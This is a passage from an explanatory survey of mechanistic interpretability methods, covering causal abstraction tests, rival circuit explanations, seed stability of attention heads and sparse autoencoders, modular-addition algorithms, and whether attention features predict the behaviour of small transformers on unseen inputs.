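A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), the partial sum is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6), the partial sum is 9 and the answer is 15. Replacing the partial sum in the first run with the one from the second changes the algorithm's answer to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the part of the network that supposedly holds the partial sum and checks whether the network also answers 14. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network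 and the algorithm agree.

The test can rule out a competing explanation, because if that part of the network held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the same swap would give 1 + 11 = 12.

But both algorithms can pass in the same network. Suppose that three hidden units hold the three inputs, and the output adds them in one step. The researcher can describe the first two units by their total and their difference, a linear recoding that loses no information. On (1, 3, 5), changing the total to 9 and keeping the difference at −2 sets the units to 3.5, 5.5 and 5, and the network outputs 14, as the first algorithm predicts. Recoding the last two units in the same way and changing their total to 11 gives 12, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass with 100 per cent accuracy, although the network never adds two of the numbers as an intermediate step.

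### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of trained networks. They chose networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, and trained them on logic tasks such as exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tests two ways of finding an explanation. In the first, "where-then-what", the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself and then interprets it. One XOR network contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly, and each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, giving about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation.

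One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, suppose an XOR circuit has two hidden neurons, one that fires when at least one input is 1 and another that fires when both are.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output could mean "the first neuron fires and the second does not" or "the two neurons differ". These readings differ only when the second neuron fires alone, which no input can cause. A researcher could force that combination, but the result would come from activations that the network never produces on its own.

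The researcher can also swap the meanings of either neuron's active and inactive states, so that the first neuron represents "neither input is 1" when it is inactive. With two choices for each neuron and two for the output, this circuit has eight interpretations. Interpretations that differ only in labelling are harmless, so a count in the hundreds may exaggerate the number of seriously competing explanations.

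The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, since they include different parts of the network. The results of the other strategy, "what-then-where", are also harder to dismiss. In this strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm and searches the network for a place where it fits. The team tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect ways to match them to its activations. In a different network, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed.

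The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, yielded 3,209 circuits. An exhaustive search is not feasible for language models, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing the settings of a circuit-finding method produces many different circuits in GPT-2 small. This is weaker evidence than an exhaustive count, because some of those circuits may be errors of the method rather than equally good explanations.

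### Maps that do the algorithm's work

The three-number example used a linear recoding, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear recodings if they are reversible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the recoding an alignment map. They prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs that task.

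The idea behind the proof is that a sufficiently complicated map can do the algorithm's work itself:

1. From a layer's activations, the map works out which input the network received.
2. It calculates the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input and stores it in one coordinate. The other coordinates keep the remaining information.
3. The researcher swaps the value in that coordinate for one from another input.
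4. The map works out what the algorithm would now answer and converts the coordinates into activations that make the network give that answer.

The network passes the test whether or not it ever calculated the variable.

The proof needs five assumptions. First, the inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can. Second, every layer keeps different inputs distinct, or step 1 would fail. Third, for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead to it, or step 4 would fail. Fourth, the network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Fifth, the network already performs the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in some models.

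Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained maps. They returned to the task of choosing between two names, using an algorithm whose only internal variable is whether the giver is named first or second. In Pythia language models with random weights, a non-linear map reached 100 per cent accuracy. These models cannot do the task, so the experiment succeeded even without the fifth assumption, and the accuracy must have come largely from the map.

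Linear maps gave more plausible results than the most complex map. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, the accuracy of the linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, while the most complex map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint.

Powerful maps did not always produce high scores. Sutter and colleagues tested a small network that judged whether two pairs of items were alike in the same way. One candidate algorithm for this network starts by copying the first item, and its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network's activations did seem to contain the item. The theorem makes a high score with a powerful map uninformative, but it does not guarantee that a researcher will get one.

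The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar problem. They argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because someone can always invent a translation between the two. Geiger and colleagues recount that many people expected stricter conditions, such as requiring interventions to match as well, to solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues proved that matching interventions are not enough if the translation is unrestricted.

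### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things with every claim: the exact quantity they are trying to learn (the estimand), the kinds of change they make or would need to make (the intervention class), and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart (the equivalence class). Their proposal applies to three familiar kinds of claim as follows.

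| Usual wording | Quantity measured | Interventions | Rivals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Layer 12 represents sentiment" | Accuracy of a linear probe on new reviews | None | The model ignores the information; the probe reads a correlate such as topic |
| "This circuit is the mechanism" | Average change in the output when the circuit's activations change | Patching or ablation on the tested prompts | Other circuits have the same effect |
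| "This is the honesty direction" | Change in the output as the steering strength varies | Adding the direction at one layer | The direction mixes several concepts, or works by a route the model does not normally use |

Which rival explanations remain depends on which observations and interventions the researcher can make. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, only an intervention can distinguish units A and C in the five-unit network.

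Researchers can sometimes prove in advance what the evidence will determine. A sparse shift autoencoder, a relative of the SAE, learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. It provably recovers the concepts, except for their order and scale, if the differences are varied enough, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The guarantee concerns what the activations contain, so researchers still need an intervention to show that the model computes with a recovered concept.

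The framework mainly helps by exposing overstated claims before anyone relies on them. However, the last column lists only the rival explanations that the researcher has thought of, so it can omit one, such as topic.

### Rerunning the same input

Joshi and colleagues also describe counterfactual claims, which answer Pearl's third question, as "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. In Pearl's method for such claims, the investigator first infers the hidden conditions behind what happened, then makes the change, and finally works out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out only the second step.

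One objection is that a neural network has no hidden conditions of this kind. The Stanford AI Lab post calls deep learning models "closed, deterministic systems", and Geiger and colleagues say that only the amount of computation required limits what researchers can observe and change in them. Researchers have a record of the input, the weights and any random choices, so they can complete all three steps by rerunning the network with the chosen activations changed.

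The objection succeeds for changes to specified activations. Joshi and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow a counterfactual claim about a particular run and say it is an open question when patching amounts to a counterfactual.

Their position is much stronger for claims about concepts. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 1 and 3, and the output is twice the first plus the second, or 5. We then ask what the output would have been if the activations had totalled 9. Raising only the first gives 15, raising only the second gives 10, and raising both equally gives 12.5. Each rerun gives an exact answer, but the question doesn't determine which one to run. The same problem arises when we ask whether a model would have refused a request had it recognised the harm. Any choice of which activations to change is itself a claim that needs evidence.

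Researchers also have to say which parts of the model they hold fixed when they intervene, as tests on GPT-2 small's name mover heads showed by comparing results with and without the backup heads frozen. Exact reruns of the model also don't solve the problem Mueller raises of overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the same effect.

### What it costs to choose

Allowing only linear maps can reduce the number of rival explanations, since it rules out the kind of map used in Sutter and colleagues' proof. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network carries out an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. In the network that compared pairs of items, earlier work had found no match between the algorithm's variables and groups of neurons, but rotating a hidden layer's activations was enough to reveal one.

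Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores information linearly. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which a linear map cannot separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear variable like this in a pretrained large language model, but this is only weak evidence that there are none, because most of the work they cite assumed linear structure from the start. Even with linear maps, more than one explanation can fit, as the three-number network shows.

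Preferring simpler explanations would also exclude a map that works by looking up answers. But this preference does not always leave a single explanation. In the five-unit network, the three single-unit circuits are equally simple, and none of them includes the cancellation between D and E. When a more complicated map is also more accurate, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the added complexity.

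A simple explanation may also fit less well. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares items correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly. The algorithm without it describes the network less accurately but may still be more useful, because it gives researchers a standard for saying that the network misrepresented the pair.

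Testing predictions on new inputs is a better way to detect maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. How the new inputs differ from the training data matters, though, because maps for random networks had done well on new prompts that used names from the training data.

XOR has only four ordinary inputs, so a researcher soon has to try unusual ones or intervene. *poking and editing the circuits*, part of a series of posts on a similarly tiny network, describes two circuits that input-output tests could not rank. Some circuits matched the full network on one range of inputs but not on another. The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that interventions helped to show which of the two circuits was better. But no new input would separate the two ways of adding three numbers, because each correctly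 predicts the result of every swap made with its own map.

The remaining option is to accept several explanations if each serves its purpose. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that such success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the chosen task but fail at the real goal. It is also hard to predict when a method will stop working without knowing why it works.

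The number of competing explanations we can tolerate depends on the task. Suppose one method finds separate features for speech and music, and another finds their sum and their difference. A linear probe can tell speech from music equally well with either pair, since it can add and subtract the features. Steering may need only the right group of directions. But an engineer who wants to remove music and leave speech alone needs the separate features, because deleting the sum or the difference would damage both.

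## What comparing many trained models can show

Tests on one trained model, however thorough, can't establish how another model works. Even if the French neuron in one network passes every probing, ablation and steering test, a second network trained from another seed may process French with a different neuron, with a direction spread over many neurons, or in some other way.

A company auditing its own model to learn why it refuses harmless questions only has to explain that model, and a fault found there needs fixing even if no other model has it. But many published claims are about a whole kind of model, such as the claim that language models use certain attention heads to copy names, and a study of one model tests such a claim on a sample of one.

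Suppose a researcher trains *n* models from randomly chosen seeds and finds the feature in all of them. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of all seeds that would produce it is at least 0.05^(1/*n*). This lower bound is 5 per cent for one model, 72 per cent for nine and 94 per cent for fifty. The figures apply only to models of the same design trained on the same data.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability lacks principles for generalising from the models it studies to others. Existing models are not a representative sample, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. Trott adds that even if automated tools analysed every new model from scratch, researchers would still need a way to state how two models are alike. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes weak similarity,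 where models run similar algorithms but encode them differently, from strong similarity, where the internal representations themselves converge. If only the weak form holds, even a complete explanation of one model may not carry over to another.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott lists five respects in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another.

| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example |
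|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | A part that does the same job | Both have heads that copy the right name |
| **Developmental** | The time at which the part forms | Both sets of heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| **Positional** | The part's layer, or its relative depth | Both sets lie about halfway through the network |
| **Relational** | The part's connections to other parts | Both sets take input from heads that notice repeated names |
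| **Configurational** | A geometric arrangement | The heads' weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

He requires at least functional correspondence to call two mechanisms the same, and treats the other kinds of correspondence as further evidence. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A finding about "head 2 of layer 3" is therefore little help in knowing where to look in another model. Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, meet these criteria well. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times during training, lie at similar relative depths and work with heads that attend to the previous token.

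### Heads that agree on when but not where

Trott tested timing and position on those previous-token heads. He used the nine seeds released for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ran 16 checkpoints of every model on ten English stories. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score is

*R* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last.

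In all four sizes, the highest score in the network rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variance across all the models. The scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

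Those correlations may overstate the agreement. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. Early Pythia checkpoints also come at doubling intervals, so the rise can be dated only to within a factor of about two.

The heads' position varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others, and positions agreed even less across model sizes. Trott identified the heads by their attention alone and did not test what they contribute to the output, so the study does not show whether they correspond in function, which is the minimum he sets himself.

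Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that help with ambiguous words. For example, the first word in "marinated lamb" or "friendly lamb" shows whether the lamb is food or an animal. In the main release of Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 directed 76 per cent of its attention from "lamb" to that first word. Across the nine other seeds, the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. Whichever layer the head was in, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This is firmer evidence about timing than the 16 checkpoints gave, because all 154 checkpoints were available for these models.

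They also ran ablations, but only on the main releases. They measured how much of the variation in people's judgements of word meaning the model's activations could explain. For the intact 14-million-weight model, this was 15 per cent. Disabling the attention of the chosen heads lowered that figure by 3 percentage points more than disabling the attention of other heads in the same layer. In the 410-million-weight model, the difference was only 0.1 points. Even in the small model, the label "disambiguation head" would overstate what these heads do, because when the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the most attentive head mostly followed the word "of".

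A much larger comparison covers whole networks. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times each. For every head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention patterns, and averaged that similarity over all the other models. In one eight-layer design, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. (Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds.)

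In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than their stable neighbours. A researcher who picks important heads there is therefore more likely to pick ones that a retrained model lacks. Training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, made heads considerably more stable. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads, which suggests that models can pass similar information between layers while distributing the computation differently among heads.

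### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The random seed also affects the SAEs used to find features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. Dictionary entries have no natural order, so the researchers paired each entry in one SAE with a unique entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. Each entry has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two entries was at least 0.7 for both directions.

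The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42 per cent of their 32,768 entries. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared entries were hard to interpret, but some had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The closest available entry in the second SAE responded to fragments of longer words. So even a feature with a good label may not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not list the features that the model truly uses.

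These SAEs kept a fixed number of the strongest entries on each input. SAEs that instead had a penalty on total strength agreed more across seeds, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of that kind had found over 90 per cent agreement. Longer training also increased agreement, but SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of axes. If two features lie in one plane, two SAEs can find that plane but choose different pairs of directions within it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports work by Gerasimov and others in which the entries that rarely matched across seeds were concentrated in subspaces that did recur. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly proposes that the feature directions of separately trained language models disagree at first but match after a suitable rotation. Because a rotation can line up any two equal-sized sets of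 mutually perpendicular directions, the convincing test is whether it also lines up features that weren't used to find the rotation.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Research on modular addition shows how a claim about one model can be extended to a whole kind of model and then run into problems. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 this way and worked out how it did so.

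The network placed each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole multiple *k* of 2π/113. It then combined the two numbers with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a matching one for the sine, which together give the angle of the sum. Each possible answer *c* received a score close to a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over five values of *k*. At the right answer all five cosines equal 1, and elsewhere they mostly cancel.

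The evidence was unusually strong for a single network. The weights and activations had the expected wave patterns, and the formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved performance. Nanda and colleagues also found broadly consistent results when they varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the prime number, originally 113.

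The earlier study had not varied the attention mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) did so in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using networks trained on addition modulo 59. They named the earlier algorithm the Clock. In a network with fixed, uniform attention, they found a different algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 1 to 7. The network has only to recognise the line. The method fails for opposite numbers, because 10 + 4 = 2 and 11 + 5 = 4 but both midpoints are at the centre. In the formula for the Pizza's scores,

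|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

the first factor is zero for such pairs. The Clock's formula lacks this factor, so the two algorithms make different predictions. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. One circle gave the right answer only 33 per cent of the time, but three together reached 91 per cent, because different circles have different blind spots.

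Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between uniform and normal. As attention approached normal, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, although all of them answered perfectly. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers the figure was 6 to 12 per cent. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain. Generalising from the first network would therefore have led to wrong conclusions about many of the others.

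### One algorithm after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the accounts together. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer more loosely. Its neurons are active for a group of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one best supported by all the frequencies together. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and the team found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. On this account, Clock and Pizza are different implementations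 of one abstract algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and grouped the neurons by frequency. In each network, two directions captured over 99 per cent of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points filled a disc. Midpoints produce a disc, whereas the Clock's sums should lie on the rim.

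This is good evidence that the Clock description is wrong about that layer, but the two networks still differ in other respects. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses to the two inputs were 99 per cent similar in the Pizza network but only 33 per cent similar in the Clock network. Networks can share a shape in one layer and differ before and after it, and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) still describes the two algorithms as qualitatively different. Whether the networks "use the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the algorithm includes, so anyone claiming that a mechanism is universal needs to specify the level of description.

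*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without writing the algorithm down. Variants of the first model are made by altering parts that do not matter to the task. The two models count as equivalent if the second model's activations are as similar to the variants' activations as the first model's are. On the task of choosing between Mary and John, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families. The test needs a reliable list of the parts that do not matter, which is hard to get when a model has backup parts.

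Researchers can also find what models share even when they can't match the models' individual parts. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that six language models with different internals share a single direction that controls whether a verb agrees with its subject.

### Bracket strings that fit two rules

A collection of models can also show whether a feature tends to accompany a behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Naomi Saphra, the critic of studying only final models, used 270 small transformers to test whether attention on familiar inputs predicts what a model will do on unfamiliar ones. An earlier workshop version, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), reported that researchers could make such predictions from observation.

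The models learned to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every string they had to accept, such as (()), satisfied two rules. It had as many opening as closing brackets, and it was nested, so that no bracket closed before it had opened. Every string they had to reject broke both rules, so a model could classify all these strings correctly by learning either rule. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers used strings such as )(, which a model that counts brackets accepts because the numbers are equal, but a model that checks nesting rejects.

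The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each combination had 15 runs with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but their results on the new ones varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as counting requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would often have been wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these models contained a vestigial circuit that they had learned to suppress only on familiar inputs.

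The researchers then examined where each head attended from the marker at the end of a familiar string. In the string `()))`, the third and fourth brackets are violations, because by then more brackets have closed than opened. Suppose a head gives the four brackets weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.45. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.40 separates the violations from the rest, so the head tracks violations on this string. The researchers classified a head as hierarchical if it separated violations in this way, by giving them either higher or lower weights than the other brackets, on at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings.

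Models with a hierarchical head usually checked nesting on the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. The head was not necessary for this, since 32 per cent of the models that rejected more than half did not have one. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned nesting.

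### Checking for confounding

If depth makes both the head and the nesting rule possible, the head will predict the rule across a mixed collection of models even if the two have no other connection. Weight decay could have the same effect, because it strongly influenced which rule a model learned. Li and colleagues checked for this by predicting the rule in held-out models. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

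| Predictor | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models from an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical head present** | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| **General attention statistics** | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| **Depth, width and weight decay** | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random split, the settings used to build a model predicted its rule better than the head did. In the right-hand column, the 30 held-out models all have the same depth and weight decay, so neither setting can help to tell them apart. Their widths differ, but width had no significant effect on the rule, so the fall to 0.54 for the settings was expected. The head's 0.73 is more informative because it shows that the head still predicts the rule among models with the same depth and weight decay. In every setting that produced a wide range of behaviour, models with the head were also more likely to check nesting than models without it.

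An unmeasured common cause, such as starting weights that happen to favour both the head and the rule, could still explain the correlation, though that would not matter for prediction.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads did so only if the string's last bracket was a violation, and otherwise attended to non-violations. To see what the heads do, Li and colleagues removed any attention pattern by forcing every head in a model to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens.

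In models with violation-detecting heads, this intervention made nesting behaviour on the new strings less common, as expected if the heads help to apply the rule. In models with sign-matching heads, it made nesting behaviour more common. Removing one head at a time, or replacing each pattern with its average, gave the same result. Models with sign-matching heads were more likely to check nesting, even though the heads themselves hindered it.

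Every new string breaks the nesting rule, so anything that made a model reject more strings would look like an improvement. But accuracy on familiar strings, half of which the models should accept, fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, so a general bias towards rejection is unlikely to explain the result.

A more serious qualification is that the contrast between the two types depends on classifying heads by their attention on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the researchers classified heads by familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types. The experiment therefore shows that some heads associated with the rule suppress it, but not that the heads a researcher would identify beforehand generally do.

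A feature can predict a behaviour and also oppose it, just as taking aspirin is correlated with having a headache but relieves it. Suppose some models learn to track how brackets are nested, while others only count them. In the models that track nesting, one path adds 3 points in favour of rejecting the string `)(`, and a head that reads the same information subtracts 1. The models that only count have neither the path nor the head. Across all the models, having the head therefore predicts rejecting `)(`, even though the head itself pushes against rejection.

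| Model | Main path | Head | Total | With the head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracks nesting** | +3 | −1 | +2 (rejects) | +3 (rejects more firmly) |
| **Only counts** | 0 | 0 | 0 (accepts) | 0 (accepts) |

Rejection is more common in models with sign-matching heads, but within a model these heads work against it. Li and colleagues think the heads may be by-products of learning to check nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts, made them more common.

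### Turning sentences into questions

The second experiment used 79 six-layer language models that differed essentially only in their random seeds, so depth and weight decay could not confound the results. The models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training examples, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so moving either gave the correct question. The two differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

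All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers gave more than 20 per cent of its attention to the main auxiliary on most familiar sentences, just before the model began the question. Of these 59 models, 45 (76 per cent) favoured the main-verb rule on new sentences, and those 45 made up 85 per cent of all the models that did. These figures imply that 8 of the other 20 models also favoured the rule.

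| | Favoured the main verb | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Head present** | 45 | 14 |
| **Head absent** | 8 | 12 |

The association is real but modest. The head predicts the right rule for 57 of the 79 models (72 per cent), while guessing "main verb" for all of them would be right for 53 (67 per cent).

Li and colleagues call these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but on familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so the attention pattern fits a first-auxiliary detector just as well. The pattern alone therefore does not justify the name, although the prediction does not depend on the name. Ablation did not support a causal role for the heads, since removing their attention patterns changed the average preference for the main verb by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect.

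### Prediction and causal proof

Li and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that predicting behaviour on unseen inputs should count as a standard of understanding in its own right. Scientists in most fields test a theory by what it predicts, and many find correlations useful before they know the mechanism. Geneticists, for instance, have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers. Li and colleagues side with the instrumentalists in philosophy of science, who judge a theory by its predictions rather than by whether the things it describes are real.

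Their results show that a causal finding can be correct for the inputs tested but a poor guide to other inputs. Ablation barely changed accuracy on familiar strings, so an engineer with only those strings might have concluded that the attention patterns were unimportant. Yet the patterns gave information about what the model would do with strings it had never seen, which could help people who deploy a model anticipate its failures. The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

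The argument for requiring causal tests is that a claim about function is a claim about what a component does. "This head helps the model to check nesting" is such a claim, and only the ablations revealed that it is false for some sign-matching heads, however well those heads predict. An engineer who believed it and strengthened those heads would probably make the model worse at checking nesting. A correlation can also weaken when the collection of models changes, as in the drop from 0.85 to 0.73.

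This kind of prediction also requires many trained models whose behavior is known. Li and colleagues could train hundreds of models and look up which rule each followed. Nobody can do this for the largest language models, where an auditor may have only one model and no record of how similar ones behaved. Li and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and acknowledge that larger models and less artificial tasks will be harder.

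Causal knowledge can improve prediction. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one. They also cite a study in which Wes Gurnee and others used their account of a model's attention to design an input that misled the model. Li and colleagues' own experiments show that a causal role is not required for prediction, though it may still often help.

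Prediction is therefore enough for deciding which models to trust on new inputs, as long as the test models resemble the ones in use, but not for repairing a model by changing the feature. The bracket models also show that it is unsafe to conclude from a failed ablation that a feature is uninformative, or from a successful prediction that it causes the model's behavior.

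## What observing and altering training can show

Researchers can study training to learn how a feature and a behaviour came to occur together, which a correlation across finished models cannot show. They can follow the feature as it forms, or alter the training so that the feature forms weakly or not at all and see what the network learns instead. Only altering the training tests learning necessity, the claim that the network could not have learned the behaviour without the feature.

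### What checkpoints add

A researcher who has a run's checkpoints can measure a feature and a skill at each of them and see when each begins to rise. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the break in a curve *f* as the training step *t* at which

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

is largest, where Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose a skill scores 50, 51, 63 and 68 per cent at checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. The expression equals 12 − 1 = 11 at the second checkpoint and 5 − 12 = −7 at the third, so the break is at the second.

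Training checkpoints can rule out the claim that a model needed a feature to learn a skill, if they show that the model had the full skill before the feature appeared. They can also reveal features that faded during training and may have left little trace in the finished model.

But a feature that appears before a skill need not have caused it. Babies usually cut teeth before they talk, yet a baby whose teeth come late still learns to talk. If a feature and a skill each emerge once during training, one will nearly always come first, even if they are unrelated. A third change in the network may also cause both. And if checkpoints are widely spaced, the feature and the skill can seem to emerge together when they didn't.

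### Adding a term to the loss

To test whether the skill depends on the feature, the researcher has to change the training. The usual way is to add a term, called a regulariser, to the loss:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ*F*

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary loss and *F* measures how strong the feature is. Training minimises *L*, so a positive λ suppresses the feature and a negative λ promotes it. The researcher trains networks with several values of λ, including zero, using several seeds for each, and compares the networks' abilities.

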